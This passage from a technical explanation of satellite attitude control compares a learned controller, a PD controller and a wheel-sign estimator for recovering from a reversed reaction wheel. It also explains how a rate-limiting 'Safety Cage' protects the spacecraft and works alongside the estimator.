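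An inner-loop network like the one that flew would probably lose control much as PD does, since it trained only on healthy wheels. If it had trained on both signs, it could use the same inputs to recover about as fast as the estimator does. But it would have no separate estimate that another program could test or an operator could read.

The Safety Cage would protect the satellite under any of these designs. It acts on the measured turning rate and then stops sending commands, so it works whichever way the wheel pushes. Once the wheels lose power, friction slows them and returns their momentum to the satellite. If the satellite and the wheel both started at rest, their momenta cancel, and the spin caused by the reversed wheel dies away as the wheel stops. Momentum that the wheels had already absorbed from outside disturbances would remain as a slow tumble. A misfiring thruster would be harder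 to undo, because switching it off does not remove the momentum it added.

The cage saves the satellite but does not restore its pointing, and operators have to reset the system before it can try again. The sign estimate can restore pointing while using only a small part of the spin the cage allows, since the satellite never turns faster than about 1 degree per second before the correction. The two can work together because the cage's limit is based on how much spin the antennas, radio link and solar power can tolerate, not on the pointing error, which grows at first even in a successful recovery.
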